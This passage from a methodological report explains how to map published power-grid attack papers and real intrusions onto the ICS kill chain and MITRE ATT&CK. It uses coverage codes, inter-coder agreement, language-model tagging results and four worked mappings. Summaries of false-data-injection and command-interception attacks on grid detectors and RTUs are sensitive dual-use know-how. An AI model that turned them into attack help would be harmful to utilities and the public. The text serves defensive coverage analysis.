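3. Extract every statement about the attacker's access, knowledge, tools and effect.
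4. Assign each statement to a kill-chain phase and an ATT&CK technique.
5. Give every stage a coverage code.
6. Record the sentence that supports the code.

Part of this method follows CISA's *Best Practices for MITRE ATT&CK Mapping* (2021, revised 2023). CISA asks analysts to find a behaviour in a report, research it, identify the tactic, then the technique and sub-technique, and finally compare their results with those of other analysts. It wrote the guide for people who map real intrusions, where the reported behaviours are things an attacker did.

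An academic paper mixes what the researchers did with what they suppose an attacker could do. The coverage codes separate the two. Three parts of this method are proposals and not part of CISA's guidance: the coverage codes, the pairing of each technique with a kill-chain phase, and the rule that every code needs a supporting sentence.

### Fixing the version and the unit

ATT&CK changes fast enough to alter a mapping within months. MITRE added a net eight sub-techniques to the industrial matrix between the April and October 2026 releases. The renamed message entries also have new numbers. For example, false measurements were T0856 in MITRE's *Spoof Reporting Message* (2020) and are now T1692.002.

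*POSTER: Automating ICS Malware Analysis with MITRE ATT&CK* (Kurt, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared five families of industrial malware and found that three used T0855, Unauthorized Command Message. MITRE withdrew that number eight months later, so a mapping should give the full ATT&CK version number, including the digit after the point, and each technique's number and name.

The unit of mapping matters because one paper may contain several attacks that require different things of the attacker. *SoK: Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* (López-Morales, Planta and colleagues, 2024) reviews 133 papers on these small industrial computers, which run machinery based on sensor readings. It gives separate entries to 119 attack methods and 70 defences. One of the reviewed papers has four entries: replaying traffic, changing a password without permission, stealing a password and clearing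 the controller's memory. Mapping that paper as a single unit would make it look like one attack with four techniques.

The survey's other rule is to assign each attack only one technique. This suits its purpose of matching attacks to defences, but it loses information that a coverage study needs. López-Morales and colleagues file one false data injection attack under Adversary-in-the-Middle and another, which requires some knowledge of a substation's configuration, under Brute Force I/O. Neither appears under Spoof Reporting Message, which was then the entry for false measurements, so a reader who looked there for research on false data would find two other attacks and miss both. It is better to list every technique an attack uses and mark one as the main technique.

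For papers on grid machine-learning models, a workable rule is to start a new unit whenever the attacker's access, knowledge, tools or effect changes. An attack by someone who has a copy of the detector and an attack by someone who can only query it are two units, even if both produce the same false readings. An attack tested on both a 14-bus and a 118-bus grid is one unit, because only the size of the experiment differs.

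### Extracting the statements and placing them

The information needed for the mapping is rarely all in the threat-model section. The attacker's write set may be there, but the fact that the attacker trained on a year of measurements may be in the experimental set-up, and the attack's need for the current grid layout may be in the limitations. Coders therefore have to read the whole paper and record each detail under access, knowledge, tools or effect.

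López-Morales and colleagues provide scales for two of these. Their access levels are 0 for a connection over the internet, 1 for the local supervisory network, 2 for the network that links a controller to its sensors, and 3 for physical access. They grade knowledge of the physical system as none, partial or extensive. Both scales apply easily to grid papers. However, an access level records only where an attack begins, so a paper can have a definite level even if it doesn't explain how the attacker gained that access.

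The table shows part of the record for an invented paper, in which false readings deceive a learned attack detector on a simulated grid.

| Statement in the paper | Type | Kill-chain phase | ATT&CK for ICS entry | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker has compromised an operator's workstation | Access | Stage 1, intrusion | None identifiable | Assumed |
| Line data sit in planning files on the utility's servers, as a published audit found | Knowledge | Stage 1, last phase | Data from Information Repositories | Argued |
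| The attacker trains a substitute detector on 1,000 simulated snapshots | Tools | Stage 2, develop | No entry exists | Simulated |
| The attacker can overwrite 12 meter readings | Access | Stage 2, deliver | Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message | Assumed |
| The operator's estimate of one line flow is wrong by 10 per cent | Effect | Stage 2, execute | Manipulation of View | Simulated |

In the ATT&CK column, building a substitute detector has no entry because it falls outside the industrial matrix, and the compromised workstation has none because the paper does not describe how it was compromised. If a coder guessed External Remote Services for the workstation, readers of a summary table could not tell the guess from a finding. Leaving the technique blank and recording only the tactic, Initial Access, is more accurate.

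For the substitute detector, a real attacker would also need recorded snapshots from the real grid, and someone would have to collect them. The paper never mentions this requirement, but the record should have another line for it, coded as assumed.

### The five coverage codes

| Code | Meaning | Example from a grid paper |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | The researchers carried out the step on real equipment or software of the kind a utility uses | A team changes a reading on a working RTU in a laboratory, and a commercial control-centre program displays the false value |
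| Simulated | They carried it out in a model of the system | A script adds Hc to the readings of a 14-bus test grid |
| Argued | They state a route and support it | The paper describes entry through a contractor's remote login and cites an incident in which this happened |
| Assumed | The attack depends on the step, but the paper gives no supported route | "The attacker can modify ten meters" |
| Not needed | The attack works without the step | An attacker corrupts a weather feed from outside the utility to mislead a load forecast, and so never has to cross into the OT network |

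A single experiment can need different codes for different steps. For example, researchers who feed readings from a simulated grid to a commercial state estimator have demonstrated how the estimator responds, but have only simulated the readings' arrival at the control centre.

The codes also don't record whether an attack succeeded. Tran and colleagues found that none of their simplified attacks got past a commercial estimator, but they had still demonstrated the test. The outcome belongs in a separate column, because otherwise a coder may mark failed experiments as missing.

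The distinction between argued and assumed is the hardest to draw. A sentence such as "an attacker could compromise an operator's account" counts as assumed because it names a position the attacker might hold but gives no route to it. The position counts as argued only if the paper describes how the attacker reaches it and gives a reason to believe that description, such as a documented incident, a published vulnerability or a measurement of exposed equipment. The evidence must also fit the route, so an incident in which criminals entered a utility's billing system does not support a claim about protective relays.

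"Not needed" also requires a reason, because it is the easiest code to misuse. The coder should be able to describe the attack from start to finish without the step. If the coder can't, and the paper doesn't mention the step, the right code is "assumed". The record should then name the later step that depends on the missing one, because the paper has no sentence to quote.

### What a yes or no would hide

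A simpler scheme would record only whether the paper covers a stage. Demonstrated and simulated would become yes, and the other three codes would become no because the researchers did not carry out the step in any of those cases.

Three papers can all have a "no" for moving from the business network into the OT network, but for different reasons. The first corrupts a public weather feed, so its attack doesn't require the move. The second describes a route through a remote-access server and cites an incident, so a reader who knows a particular utility can check whether the route exists there. The third assumes the attacker is already inside, and is the only one that leaves the difficulty of the move entirely open.

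Yes-or-no coding also makes totals less informative. Suppose an attack has ten stages, of which the researchers simulated three, argued one and assumed four, while two were not needed. A yes-or-no count gives coverage of 3 out of 10, or 30 per cent. Dropping the unneeded stages raises this to 3 out of 8, or about 38 per cent, and also accepting the argued stage as covered raises it to 4 out of 8, or 50 per cent. Each figure is defensible for some purpose, but a reader given only the first cannot work out the other two. A study should publish the counts for all five codes so that readers can combine them as they need.

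### Common errors

In the 2023 revision of its guide, CISA warns of three mistakes: drawing conclusions from too little evidence, missing techniques that a report only implies, and choosing the wrong one of two similar techniques. Analysts make slightly different forms of all three mistakes when they map academic papers.

An attack's effect and the action that caused it need separate evidence. Coders who jump to conclusions usually do so by inferring the tactic from the result. For example, a coder may enter Impair Process Control because a simulation ends with an overloaded line, even though the simulated attack changed only what the operator saw and the paper assumed that the operator would respond badly. *Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping of ICS Telemetry to ATT&CK for ICS* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in plant data, where a change in a valve's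 position does not prove that anyone sent an unauthorised command.

Another error is to count a citation as a demonstration, which could make one laboratory experiment look like dozens as later papers cite it. For example, a paper may state that attackers can reach substation devices and cite an earlier experiment that did so. The earlier researchers demonstrated the step, so the code can go in their paper's entry. In the citing paper's entry, the step counts as argued at best, and only if the earlier experiment used comparable equipment.

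False measurements and false commands each appear under two tactics, so an attack that uses both fills four places in the matrix. Kurt and colleagues count techniques under each tactic, which is reasonable for a heatmap, but adding up the columns would count some techniques more than once.

Remote Services is similarly ambiguous because the copy of the catalogue on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, lists it under both Initial Access and Lateral Movement. The attacker's purpose determines which tactic to record. Logging in to the OT network from outside is Initial Access, and using the same service to move between servers is Lateral Movement. If the attacker does both, the record should have two lines, but the total should count the technique once.

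CISA's revision also covers analytical bias. *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs, More Than the Sum of Their Parts?* (2025) quotes Jiang and colleagues, who call mapping a "resource-intensive and subjective process, often prone to bias". Habit is a likely source of bias when mapping grid papers. A coder who has just mapped ten attacks as Adversary-in-the-Middle will tend to see an intercepted connection in the eleventh, even though the paper may state only that the readings changed. This bias is easier to detect if two coders read the papers in different random orders.

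Recording a supporting sentence beside each code is the best protection against simple mistakes, which happen even in careful work. In the text of their survey, López-Morales and colleagues place the password-stealing attack at access level 1 (the supervisory network), but their summary table lists it at level 0 (access over the internet). A quoted sentence would let a reader tell which level is right without going back to the original paper.

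### Measuring agreement between two coders

Two people should code the same attacks independently before they discuss them. The simplest measure of their consistency is the share of cells on which they agree, but this flatters them, because two people who filled in the table at random would also agree on many cells. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

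Suppose two coders map five attacks onto the twelve industrial tactics, which gives 60 cells, and mark each tactic as present or absent.

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: present | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Coder A: absent | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 19 | 41 | 60 |

They agree on 15 + 36 = 51 cells, so pₒ is 51/60, or 0.85. Coder A marks 20 of the 60 cells as present and coder B marks 19. By chance both would say present in (20/60) × (19/60), or about 0.106, of the cells, and both would say absent in (40/60) × (41/60), or about 0.456. Adding these gives a pₑ of about 0.561, and

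κ = (0.85 − 0.561) / (1 − 0.561) ≈ 0.66.

Kappa depends heavily on how many cells are marked absent. If the coders' disagreements again split 5 and 4, but both coders marked only 2 cells present and 49 absent, agreement would still be 0.85, but chance agreement would rise to 0.81 and kappa would fall to about 0.22. This matters for technique-level mappings because any one attack uses only a few of the 78 techniques. Two coders can agree on nearly every cell because they both mark most of them absent, yet disagree about most of the techniques either one found.

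Kappa for present and absent can also be high when coders disagree about which of the five codes applies. Suppose that in 6 of the 36 cases where both coders said absent, one meant assumed and the other meant not needed. Their agreement on the full scheme drops from 0.85 to 0.75. Studies should therefore calculate kappa on the five codes. A weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less, makes sense only for demonstrated, simulated, argued and assumed, because these run from strong evidence to none and "not needed" doesn't fit on that scale.

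*Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) shows how consistently trained people can assign techniques. Two of the researchers labelled 2,076 sentences from 83 reports of real intrusions with Enterprise techniques. They checked samples of each other's work, relabelled 981 sentences on which agreement was low, and settled the remaining disputes in a meeting. Their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.68 across 114 techniques and was below their target of 0.7 for 49 of them.

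Even that average is somewhat unreliable, because the two checks covered only 195 and 98 sentences. In the whole dataset, 27 of the techniques occur only once, so there was very little to compare for the rare ones. Coders of academic papers will probably agree less often, since they must also judge whether a step was argued or assumed. A kappa of about 0.66 would be respectable on a first attempt, and the disagreements would show which definitions need tightening.

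### How well language models assign techniques

Mapping hundreds of papers by hand is slow, and researchers have tried for years to automate assigning ATT&CK techniques. They usually report precision (the share of assigned techniques that are correct), recall (the share of correct techniques that the system found), and F1, which combines the two and equals 1 for a perfect system. Results from 2025 and 2026 range from poor to fairly good, and much of the variation comes from differences in the task.

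Single sentences are the hardest input to map. Ryan and colleagues gave seven open models their labelled sentences and a list of 211 techniques. The best model, DeepSeek-V2.5, reached an F1 of 0.22. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that looked up the relevant ATT&CK descriptions before answering scored 0.32. These are older models, and the researchers ran them in compressed form, so the scores are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of what the best current systems can do.

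Systems that extract attack techniques score higher when they can combine evidence from many documents. In *Beyond Single Reports*, Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026) ran 29 extraction methods, from hand-written rules to a small language model, on 90 reports about three attack campaigns, then pooled the techniques found for each campaign. The best F1 was 0.79 for SolarWinds but only 0.55 for XZ Utils. In an earlier comparison, the same methods had reached at most 0.73 on single reports. Most methods stopped improving after 5 to 15 reports. Normally only one paper describes an academic attack, so there are no other reports to pool.

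Stronger models do better from raw evidence. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) ran 45 malware samples in an isolated test environment and gave the logs to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2. All three models scored 0.71 or 0.72, compared with 0.16 for a standard library of detection rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

The two models had nearly identical scores but made different errors. Of the 254 labelled techniques in the logs, Claude Opus 4.8 found 227 but also assigned 161 that the evidence did not support. GLM 5.2 found only 186 and wrongly assigned 74. In a study of coverage, Claude's errors would make papers look far more complete than they are. GLM's total of 260 would be close to the correct 254 even though more than a quarter of its assignments were wrong, so checking a model's totals against a human coder's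 is not enough.

Vasan and colleagues conclude that the models have good knowledge of the techniques but trouble judging whether the evidence in a log supports them. For ten techniques, every model both missed real cases and reported false ones. Ryan and colleagues found that models also rely too much on keywords. One model assigned Data Staged, a technique for gathering stolen data, to a sentence about an attacker who "staged" a ransomware file. The phrase "false data injection" could cause the same mistake, because Enterprise includes Process Injection, which has nothing to do with measurements. Haque and colleagues attribute up to a third of misclassifications to similarity between techniques.

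The scoring rule can also change the result. In *An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets* (2025), the best text-matching model identified the main technique for 21 per cent of attack types and some other correct technique for 57 per cent. The headline accuracy of 79 per cent combines the two. The 21 per cent figure is more relevant to a coverage study, which needs the right technique in the right place.

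Most of this work concerns the Enterprise matrix. Kampourakis and colleagues tested the industrial one, using sensor and equipment records from a water-treatment testbed. Their system compared the records with a digital twin (a running model of the plant), then used a language model to assign the techniques. It found between five and seven of ten attack episodes, depending on the run. Mean recall was 0.633 with or without the twin. The twin reduced false positives by about a third, but it had no such advantage on two other datasets.

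The system also linked the techniques into a sequence, and wrong assignments led to links that looked plausible but had no support. Anyone who maps papers onto the kill chain runs the same risk, because one mistaken technique can make the neighbouring steps seem necessary.

Academic attack papers differ from all these inputs because much of their threat model is hypothetical. *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes a system that generates possible attacks against a design, points out that most mapping tools assume the text describes something that happened. In its tests, standard text-matching models struggled with hypothetical attack steps. None of these studies asked a model to distinguish demonstrated steps from assumed ones.

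A model can usefully search a paper for statements about access, knowledge, tools and effect, and return the exact wording of each. A program can check that each quoted sentence appears in the paper. Two people then assign the techniques and codes, and read a sample of papers in full to find what the model missed.

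## Four papers mapped stage by stage

Of the four papers mapped here, one presents an attack on a learned detector, two present defences and test them against simulated attackers, and one reports an experiment on real equipment. For each paper, the mapping covers only the main attack its researchers tested.

### Deceiving a detector with its own past outputs

Some proposed detectors locate transmission lines that an attacker has disconnected or altered. In *HKD-ACPA*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that hides such lines from the detector and causes false alarms on intact ones. Within one monitoring cycle, the attacker disables or alters lines in a target area, blocks the measurements from that area, and changes a few measurements at the buses around it. Without measurements from the area itself, the detector depends heavily on those neighbouring buses.

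Unlike most earlier attacks, this one requires neither the detector's internal details nor the chance to send it trial inputs during the attack. The attacker knows the local grid layout and line properties, and has past measurements from the area and the detector's outputs from the grid's data at those times. These records are enough to train a surrogate model that imitates the detector. A second model corrects the surrogate's scores, cutting their mean squared error by about two thirds. An automated search against the surrogate then picks which readings to change and by how much, up to 25 per cent of each reading.

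Ren and colleagues tested the attack on two simulated grids, using 1,000 cases on each and changing at most nine readings per case.

| | 30-bus grid | 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's F1 before any false data | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| F1 after random changes | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| F1 after the designed changes | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Success rate, random changes | 24% | 25% |
| Success rate, designed changes | 74% | 46% |

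The success rates cover only the cases in which the detector had found every attacked line beforehand, which were 258 on the smaller grid and 408 on the larger. An attack succeeded if the detector then missed at least one line. The designed attack therefore hid at least one line in about 190 of the 1,000 cases on each grid. Random tampering succeeded about a quarter of the time, so the surrogate and search added 50 percentage points to the success rate on the smaller grid and 21 on the larger.

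The false readings do not have to satisfy the power-flow equations. Ren and colleagues limit the size of each change but report no residual test. They suggest consistency checks as a defence. A control centre that ran the usual bad-data check first might catch some of these changes.

In the kill chain, training the surrogate and running the search belong to development, and the detector's errors belong to execution. Ren and colleagues assume all the earlier phases. They say the attacker gets the past outputs "by eavesdropping on communication channels", but do not identify the channels or explain how anyone reaches them. They also do not specify whether the attacker disables a line with a breaker command or by damaging it on site. The attack works either way, so the mapping does not need Impair Process Control, which covers only the breaker command.

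### A defence against an attacker who reads everything

An attacker who wants to falsify a particular reading has to know which data stream carries it. *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that keeps changing the labels on the streams. It protects phasor measurement units (PMUs), sensors that send synchronised readings 30 to 60 times a second. A device called a concentrator collects the readings, shuffles some of the sensor labels and sends the data to the control centre, which restores the correct order. A change meant for one sensor's reading then alters another sensor's reading, where the bad-data check is more likely to flag it.

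The control centre can restore the order either with a seed, a secret number it shares with the concentrator, or by predicting each sensor's reading and matching the arriving values to the predictions. The seed method takes under 2 milliseconds but fails if someone steals the seed, while matching takes about 90 milliseconds and needs no secret. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards for good outcomes, chooses how many sensors to shuffle, which ones, and what share to restore with the seed.

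The assumed attacker knows the bad-data check and the generators' parameters in full, reads every PMU and IED measurement, and can alter data on either side of the concentrator. Only the seed's channel and the PMU hardware are out of reach.

On three simulated grids, between 1.7 and 2.9 per cent of attacks were stealthy, meaning they hit the intended sensor and escaped detection. On the 14-bus grid, 32 per cent of the false readings hit their intended sensor and the check missed 7 per cent of the compromised sensors. Multiplying the two gives a stealthy share of 2.2 per cent. In a separate test without shuffling, the stealthy share on that grid was 31 per cent.

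The check caught 69 per cent of the compromised sensors even without shuffling, which is hard to reconcile with the threat model. An attacker who knows the check completely should be able to avoid it, as the Hc construction does, so the simulated attacker was apparently weaker than the one Haider and colleagues describe.

The paper also tests an adaptive attacker, a learning program that could see the defender's latest settings. The stealthy share stayed below 2.6 per cent, but on the 14-bus grid the error in the recovered readings at the targeted sensors rose from 15 to 38 per cent. In another test, a real-time simulator ran the 118-bus grid with 18 virtual PMUs and one physical one. ROAM neutralised 290 of 342 attacked data frames, or 85 per cent. Detection reached 83 per cent by the end of the session, compared with 93 per cent in the ordinary simulation.

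The mapping uses the baseline attacker. Haider and colleagues name interception at a compromised concentrator as a way to inject data and cite earlier work on it. This is barely enough to count delivery as argued, because they do not explain how anyone reaches the concentrator. They also cite Stuxnet and two other industrial intrusions to show that the threat is real. None of these citations describes a route to every PMU on a grid, so the intrusion remains assumed.

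The attacker's stated aim is to disturb the automatic control of generators and, through it, the grid's frequency. The experiments measure detection and estimation error but not frequency, so the Impair Process Control tactic is also assumed.

The missing Stage 1 affects how far the defence can be trusted. The attacker must have learned the parameters of the bad-data check. If they came from a stolen manual, the seed would still be safe, but an attacker who found them on the control centre's servers might find the seed there too. When the attacker had the seed and the control centre relied on the seed alone, shuffling 20 per cent of the sensors raised the stealthy share on the 14-bus grid to 46 per cent, which is worse than no shuffling. Restoring some sensors by prediction should limit the damage, but Haider and colleagues leave testing the combined system with a stolen seed to future work.

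### Blocked measurements and a disconnected line

The attacker in *AdaptoNet* (Elias, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) needs much less information. The attacker disconnects one line and blocks every measurement from the region around it, so that a learned detector misses the outage. Elias and colleagues chose blocking because they consider it computationally prohibitive to craft false values that obey the grid's physics. That overstates the difficulty for someone who knows the grid's equations, since computing Hc takes one multiplication, but blocking data does not require knowing them.

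On four simulated grids with 30 to 118 buses, blocking data from about 10 per cent of the buses cut a standard detector's F1 from 0.89–0.99 to below 0.12. The researchers filled the gaps with zeros, which the detector could not distinguish from real readings, and they call this a strawman. F1 would probably have fallen less if the detector had handled missing data sensibly.

AdaptoNet keeps a detector trained on complete data and adds a second network that receives a list of the missing measurements. Its F1 was 0.87 to 0.93 with 10 per cent of buses blocked and 0.81 to 0.87 with 20 per cent.

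These scores depend on favourable conditions. The operator knows exactly which region is blocked, and each region has its own alarm threshold and its own network, trained only on outages inside that region. Elias and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on what a single threshold for all regions would achieve. They also excluded lines whose removal made the power-flow calculation fail, including 25 of the 80 lines on the 57-bus grid.

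The threat model makes two claims about access that need different codes. The blocking is argued, because Elias and colleagues cite research on attacks that flood communication links with traffic. They describe the outage as "achievable remotely on intelligent electronic devices" but don't explain how the attacker would reach such a device in the chosen region. The 2015 attack in Ukraine, cited in their introduction, shows only that intruders have caused outages. Delivery needs both parts, so it is coded as assumed.

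The attacker can skip several steps. The attacker uses no readings, so there is nothing to collect, and the missing data are obvious to the operator, so the attack does not rely on evasion. Disconnecting the line uses a function the device already has, so the attacker does not have to install or modify anything. The attacker presumably still builds and tests the tools, since Assante and Lee expect even a simple flooding attack to need a trial.

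### False commands on real equipment

*Investigating Man-in-the-Middle-based False Data Injection* (Sen, van der Velde et al., 2021) is a laboratory study that used a small distribution grid with a 630 kVA transformer, two solar inverters, a battery and several loads, all of them physical. A dummy control client stood in for the control centre and sent commands through RTUs. The researchers built an interception tool and placed it on the links to two of the RTUs. A coordinator on the same network controlled both interception points.

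For the first 500 seconds the tool passed traffic on unchanged. The control client sent commands to reduce one inverter's output to 30 and 50 per cent of its rated power and to discharge the battery. At about 600 seconds the tool sent the inverter a command for 100 per cent, and at about 750 seconds it sent the battery a command that reversed the client's. Both devices responded as they had to genuine commands.

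Sen and colleagues call this false data injection, but in the experiment they falsified commands, not measurements. The attack therefore maps to the ATT&CK entry Unauthorized Message: Command Message, rather than the entry for false measurements that the title suggests.

The researchers also found traces of the attack in the network traffic: inconsistent hardware addresses, unfamiliar network addresses, longer delays, mismatched message counters, and confirmations of commands that the control client had never sent. A simulation that only adds numbers to a list of readings produces none of these traces, so it cannot show whether a defender would notice them.

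Sen and colleagues state that their experiment covers the later stages of an attack and assumes the attacker already has physical access. The experiment demonstrates all of Stage 2, but it covers the field devices better than the control room because the client was a stand-in and no operator was watching.

### The four mappings in one table

The tactics below come from version 20.1 of MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, and the technique names in this section come from version 19.1. Where a cell covers several steps with different codes, the kill-chain rows show the weakest code among the steps the attack needs, because an attacker has to complete the whole phase. The tactic rows show the strongest code, because they record whether a paper covers any behaviour of that kind. For assumed steps, the cell gives what the attack depends on or what the researchers left out.

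| Phase or tactic | HKD-ACPA attack | Attack on ROAM | Attack on AdaptoNet | Laboratory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1** | | | | |
| Planning | Assumed: knowledge of the local grid | Assumed: knowledge of the utility's systems | Assumed: choice of line and links | Assumed: knowledge of the network |
| Preparation | Assumed: a means of entry | Assumed: a means of entry | Assumed: a means of entry | Assumed: a means of entry |
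| Intrusion | Assumed: no route to the channels | Assumed: no route to the sensors' data | Assumed: no route to the device | Assumed: physical access taken as given |
| Management and enablement | Assumed: coordination of three attacks | Assumed: control over many time steps | Assumed: timing of outage and blocking | Demonstrated: coordinator controls the tool |
| Sustainment to execution | Assumed: past readings and outputs | Assumed: check's parameters, live readings | Assumed: finding and reaching the device | Assumed: finding the right links |
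| **Stage 2** | | | | |
| Develop | Simulated: surrogate and search | Simulated: 1,500 attack scenarios | Assumed: tools for flooding and tripping | Demonstrated: interception tool |
| Test | Simulated: selection on validation data | Assumed: no trial before use | Assumed: no trial before use | Demonstrated: 500 seconds without interference |
| Deliver | Assumed: write access to channels | Argued: interception at a concentrator | Assumed: support for blocking only | Demonstrated: commands reach the RTUs |
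| Install or modify | Assumed: a way to alter data in transit | Assumed: a way to alter data in transit | Not needed: device already has the function | Demonstrated: tool on two links |
| Execute | Simulated: detector misses lines | Simulated: errors in recovered readings | Simulated: detector misses the outage | Demonstrated: inverter and battery respond |
| **ATT&CK for ICS** | | | | |
| Initial Access | Assumed: as for intrusion | Assumed: as for intrusion | Assumed: as for intrusion | Assumed: as for intrusion |
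| Execution | Assumed: code that alters readings | Assumed: code that alters readings | Assumed: operation of the device | Not needed: code runs on added hardware |
| Persistence | Assumed: time to gather a history | Assumed: gradual changes over time | Not needed: one session is enough | Not needed: one session is enough |
| Privilege Escalation | Not needed: a tap could suffice | Not needed: a stolen account could suffice | Not needed: a stolen account could suffice | Not needed: physical access |
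| Evasion | Simulated: readings mislead the detector | Simulated: readings designed to pass the check | Not needed: operator can see the gap | Demonstrated: tap at the switch misses the commands |
| Discovery | Assumed: which channels to use | Assumed: which streams to change | Assumed: which links and device | Assumed: which links to intercept |
| Lateral Movement | Assumed: access at several points | Assumed: access at several points | Assumed: path to the device | Not needed: placement by hand |
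| Collection | Assumed: eavesdropping | Argued: interception | Not needed: attack uses no readings | Demonstrated: interception |
| Command and Control | Assumed: as for management | Assumed: as for management | Assumed: as for management | Demonstrated: as for management |
| Inhibit Response Function | Simulated: blocked readings | Not needed: no blocking | Simulated: blocked readings | Not needed: no blocking |
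| Impair Process Control | Not needed: line damage by hand | Assumed: no frequency results | Simulated: line removed from the model | Demonstrated: false settings |
| Impact | Simulated: false view | Simulated: false view | Simulated: lost view | Demonstrated: manipulated control |

### Whether past outputs require earlier access

Ren and colleagues call their setting "zero-query" because the attacker never sends the detector a trial input, but the attacker still needs a record of the detector's outputs. In the kill chain, intercepting communications and copying data out belong to the last phase of Stage 1, so the attack depends on an earlier data-collection campaign that the researchers do not describe.

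That campaign probably has to reach the control centre, where the detector's outputs would originate. An attacker listening at a substation would see the measurements sent from there but not the outputs, unless the control centre sent the results back out. Using past outputs requires collecting them earlier. If a supplier ran the detector in its own cloud, the attacker could do that there without entering the utility's network.

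The records must also include the detector's raw score for each line, which the surrogate learns from and which contains more information than a verdict. In the simulation, the detector produced these scores while the attacker was already blocking the target area's measurements, and often while lines there were under attack. A utility that had never experienced such an attack would have no records like these. The only training set Ren and colleagues describe has 48,000 samples for each grid, though they call the history limited.

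ATT&CK has entries for this work. MITRE defines Network Sniffing as capturing information from a network, regardless of who it was meant for. Theft of Operational Information covers data stolen to prepare for later operations, but the matrix places it under Impact, the last column, so a mapper who looks for early steps only in the early columns will miss it.

### Whether training a model counts as building a tool

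The surrogate fits Assante and Lee's definition of Stage 2 development because it imitates one detector for one area and the attacker trains it on stolen data. Ren and colleagues also trained a separate search policy across 50,000 practice attacks for each limit on the number of changed readings. If the utility retrained its detector or rearranged the local grid, the attacker might have to repeat much of this work.

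The code "simulated" marks steps that researchers carried out in an experiment, with no attacker involved. Training the surrogate is one of these steps.

ROAM's adaptive attacker has to be mapped separately and is harder to map. It trained for 10,000 steps against a fixed copy of the defence, gaining reward for errors in the recovered readings and losing it when the check caught compromised sensors. An outsider normally can't see either result. A real attacker would need a working copy of the defence and a model of the grid, or would have to practise on the live system. ROAM simulates development and testing for this attacker, but the mapping needs another Stage 1 assumption, that someone has obtained the material needed to build the copy.

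AdaptoNet involves training too, but the model belongs to the defender. It does not count towards the attacker's development.

### Whether a position between two devices counts as lateral movement

Sen and colleagues physically connected their tool between the control client and the field devices, deep inside the OT network. They demonstrated what an attacker can do from that position. A remote intruder would have had to move through the network to get there, but the researchers did not demonstrate a way to do so, so their attack does not count as Lateral Movement.

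MITRE lists Adversary-in-the-Middle under Collection, not Lateral Movement. MITRE's *Adversary-in-the-Middle* describes the technique as one for attackers who already have "privileged network access", so using it doesn't show how they got that access.

The code for Lateral Movement depends on how the attacker got the tool into position. An intruder who enters a substation and connects a device by hand does not need to move through the network, and the laboratory set-up matches this case. Sen and colleagues also mention a compromised network switch as a possible location for the tool. An attacker who took over the switch remotely would probably have to move through the network first, so Lateral Movement would be coded as assumed. Both RTUs in the laboratory shared one switch, but on a real grid they might be in different substations, which would require two break-ins.

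### What four papers can support

Of the 20 Stage 1 cells, 19 are assumed. The exception is the laboratory's coordinator, which controlled the tool from inside the network. Real equipment let the laboratory study demonstrate every Stage 2 step, but it made almost no difference to Stage 1. A paper can therefore be realistic about an attack's effects and still leave out how the attacker got in.

The table does not show how much access each assumption gives the attacker, so counting assumed cells would treat unequal assumptions as equal. ROAM and AdaptoNet both assume intrusion, but ROAM's attacker reads every sensor on the grid, while AdaptoNet's needs control of one line and the communication links of one region.

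No second coder has checked the table, and some cells could reasonably change. Another coder might mark ROAM's delivery as "assumed", because Haider and colleagues support it with only a sentence and two citations. If the HKD-ACPA attacker disconnected lines by sending commands, the Impair Process Control cell would change to "simulated".

The table also cannot establish a trend. These papers were chosen to differ from one another, and even a random sample of four would be weak evidence. If only half of all attack papers assumed the intrusion, all four papers in a random sample would do so about one time in 16. The pattern in the dates also depends on which papers were chosen. The only paper with real equipment is from 2021 and the three simulations are from 2026, and choosing a recent laboratory study and three old simulations would have reversed this.

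## Real grid intrusions mapped the same way

In the four academic mappings, most of Stage 1 was assumed. In a real intrusion the attacker completed every step the attack needed, but investigators can establish only some of them. Mapping an incident therefore means coding the evidence for each step:

- Established: investigators have direct evidence, such as logs, recovered malware or accounts from staff.
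- Inferred: they concluded that the step happened from other evidence.
- Unknown: the attack needed the step, but the reports do not explain how it happened.
- Not needed: the attack worked without the step.
- None documented: nothing shows that the attack got that far.

### Ukraine in 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for several hours. Lee, Assante and Conway (2016) mapped the attack onto the ICS Cyber Kill Chain in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, a report for SANS and E-ISAC. E-ISAC shares security information among North American electricity companies.

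The intruders entered the companies' business networks more than six months before the outage, through emails with infected Office documents. They stole logins there and used them to enter the control networks over the companies' own remote connections. On the day of the outage, they took over operators' workstations and opened breakers at at least 27 substations. They also wiped computers and disabled communication devices at substations, which delayed recovery but did not cause the outage.

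Lee and colleagues write that the attack followed the kill chain "completely", but they had direct evidence for only some of the steps. Nobody reported seeing reconnaissance. The team infers it from the coordination of the attacks, which hit all three companies within 30 minutes. They also conclude with high confidence that the attackers tested their tools, because success by luck was unlikely. Lee and Assante had published the kill chain the year before, so this mapping illustrates the model but does not test it independently.

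Accounts of the attack's scale and timing differ. A case study by CyOTE (2025), a programme on the security of operational technology, counts more than 50 substations and dates the groundwork to May 2014. Lee and colleagues start their timeline in March 2015. Their report gives a total of at least 27 substations for all three companies, but elsewhere lists 30 for one of them. It also says in one place that the attackers copied data out, and in another that there is too little information to tell whether they did.

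### Ukraine in 2016 and 2022

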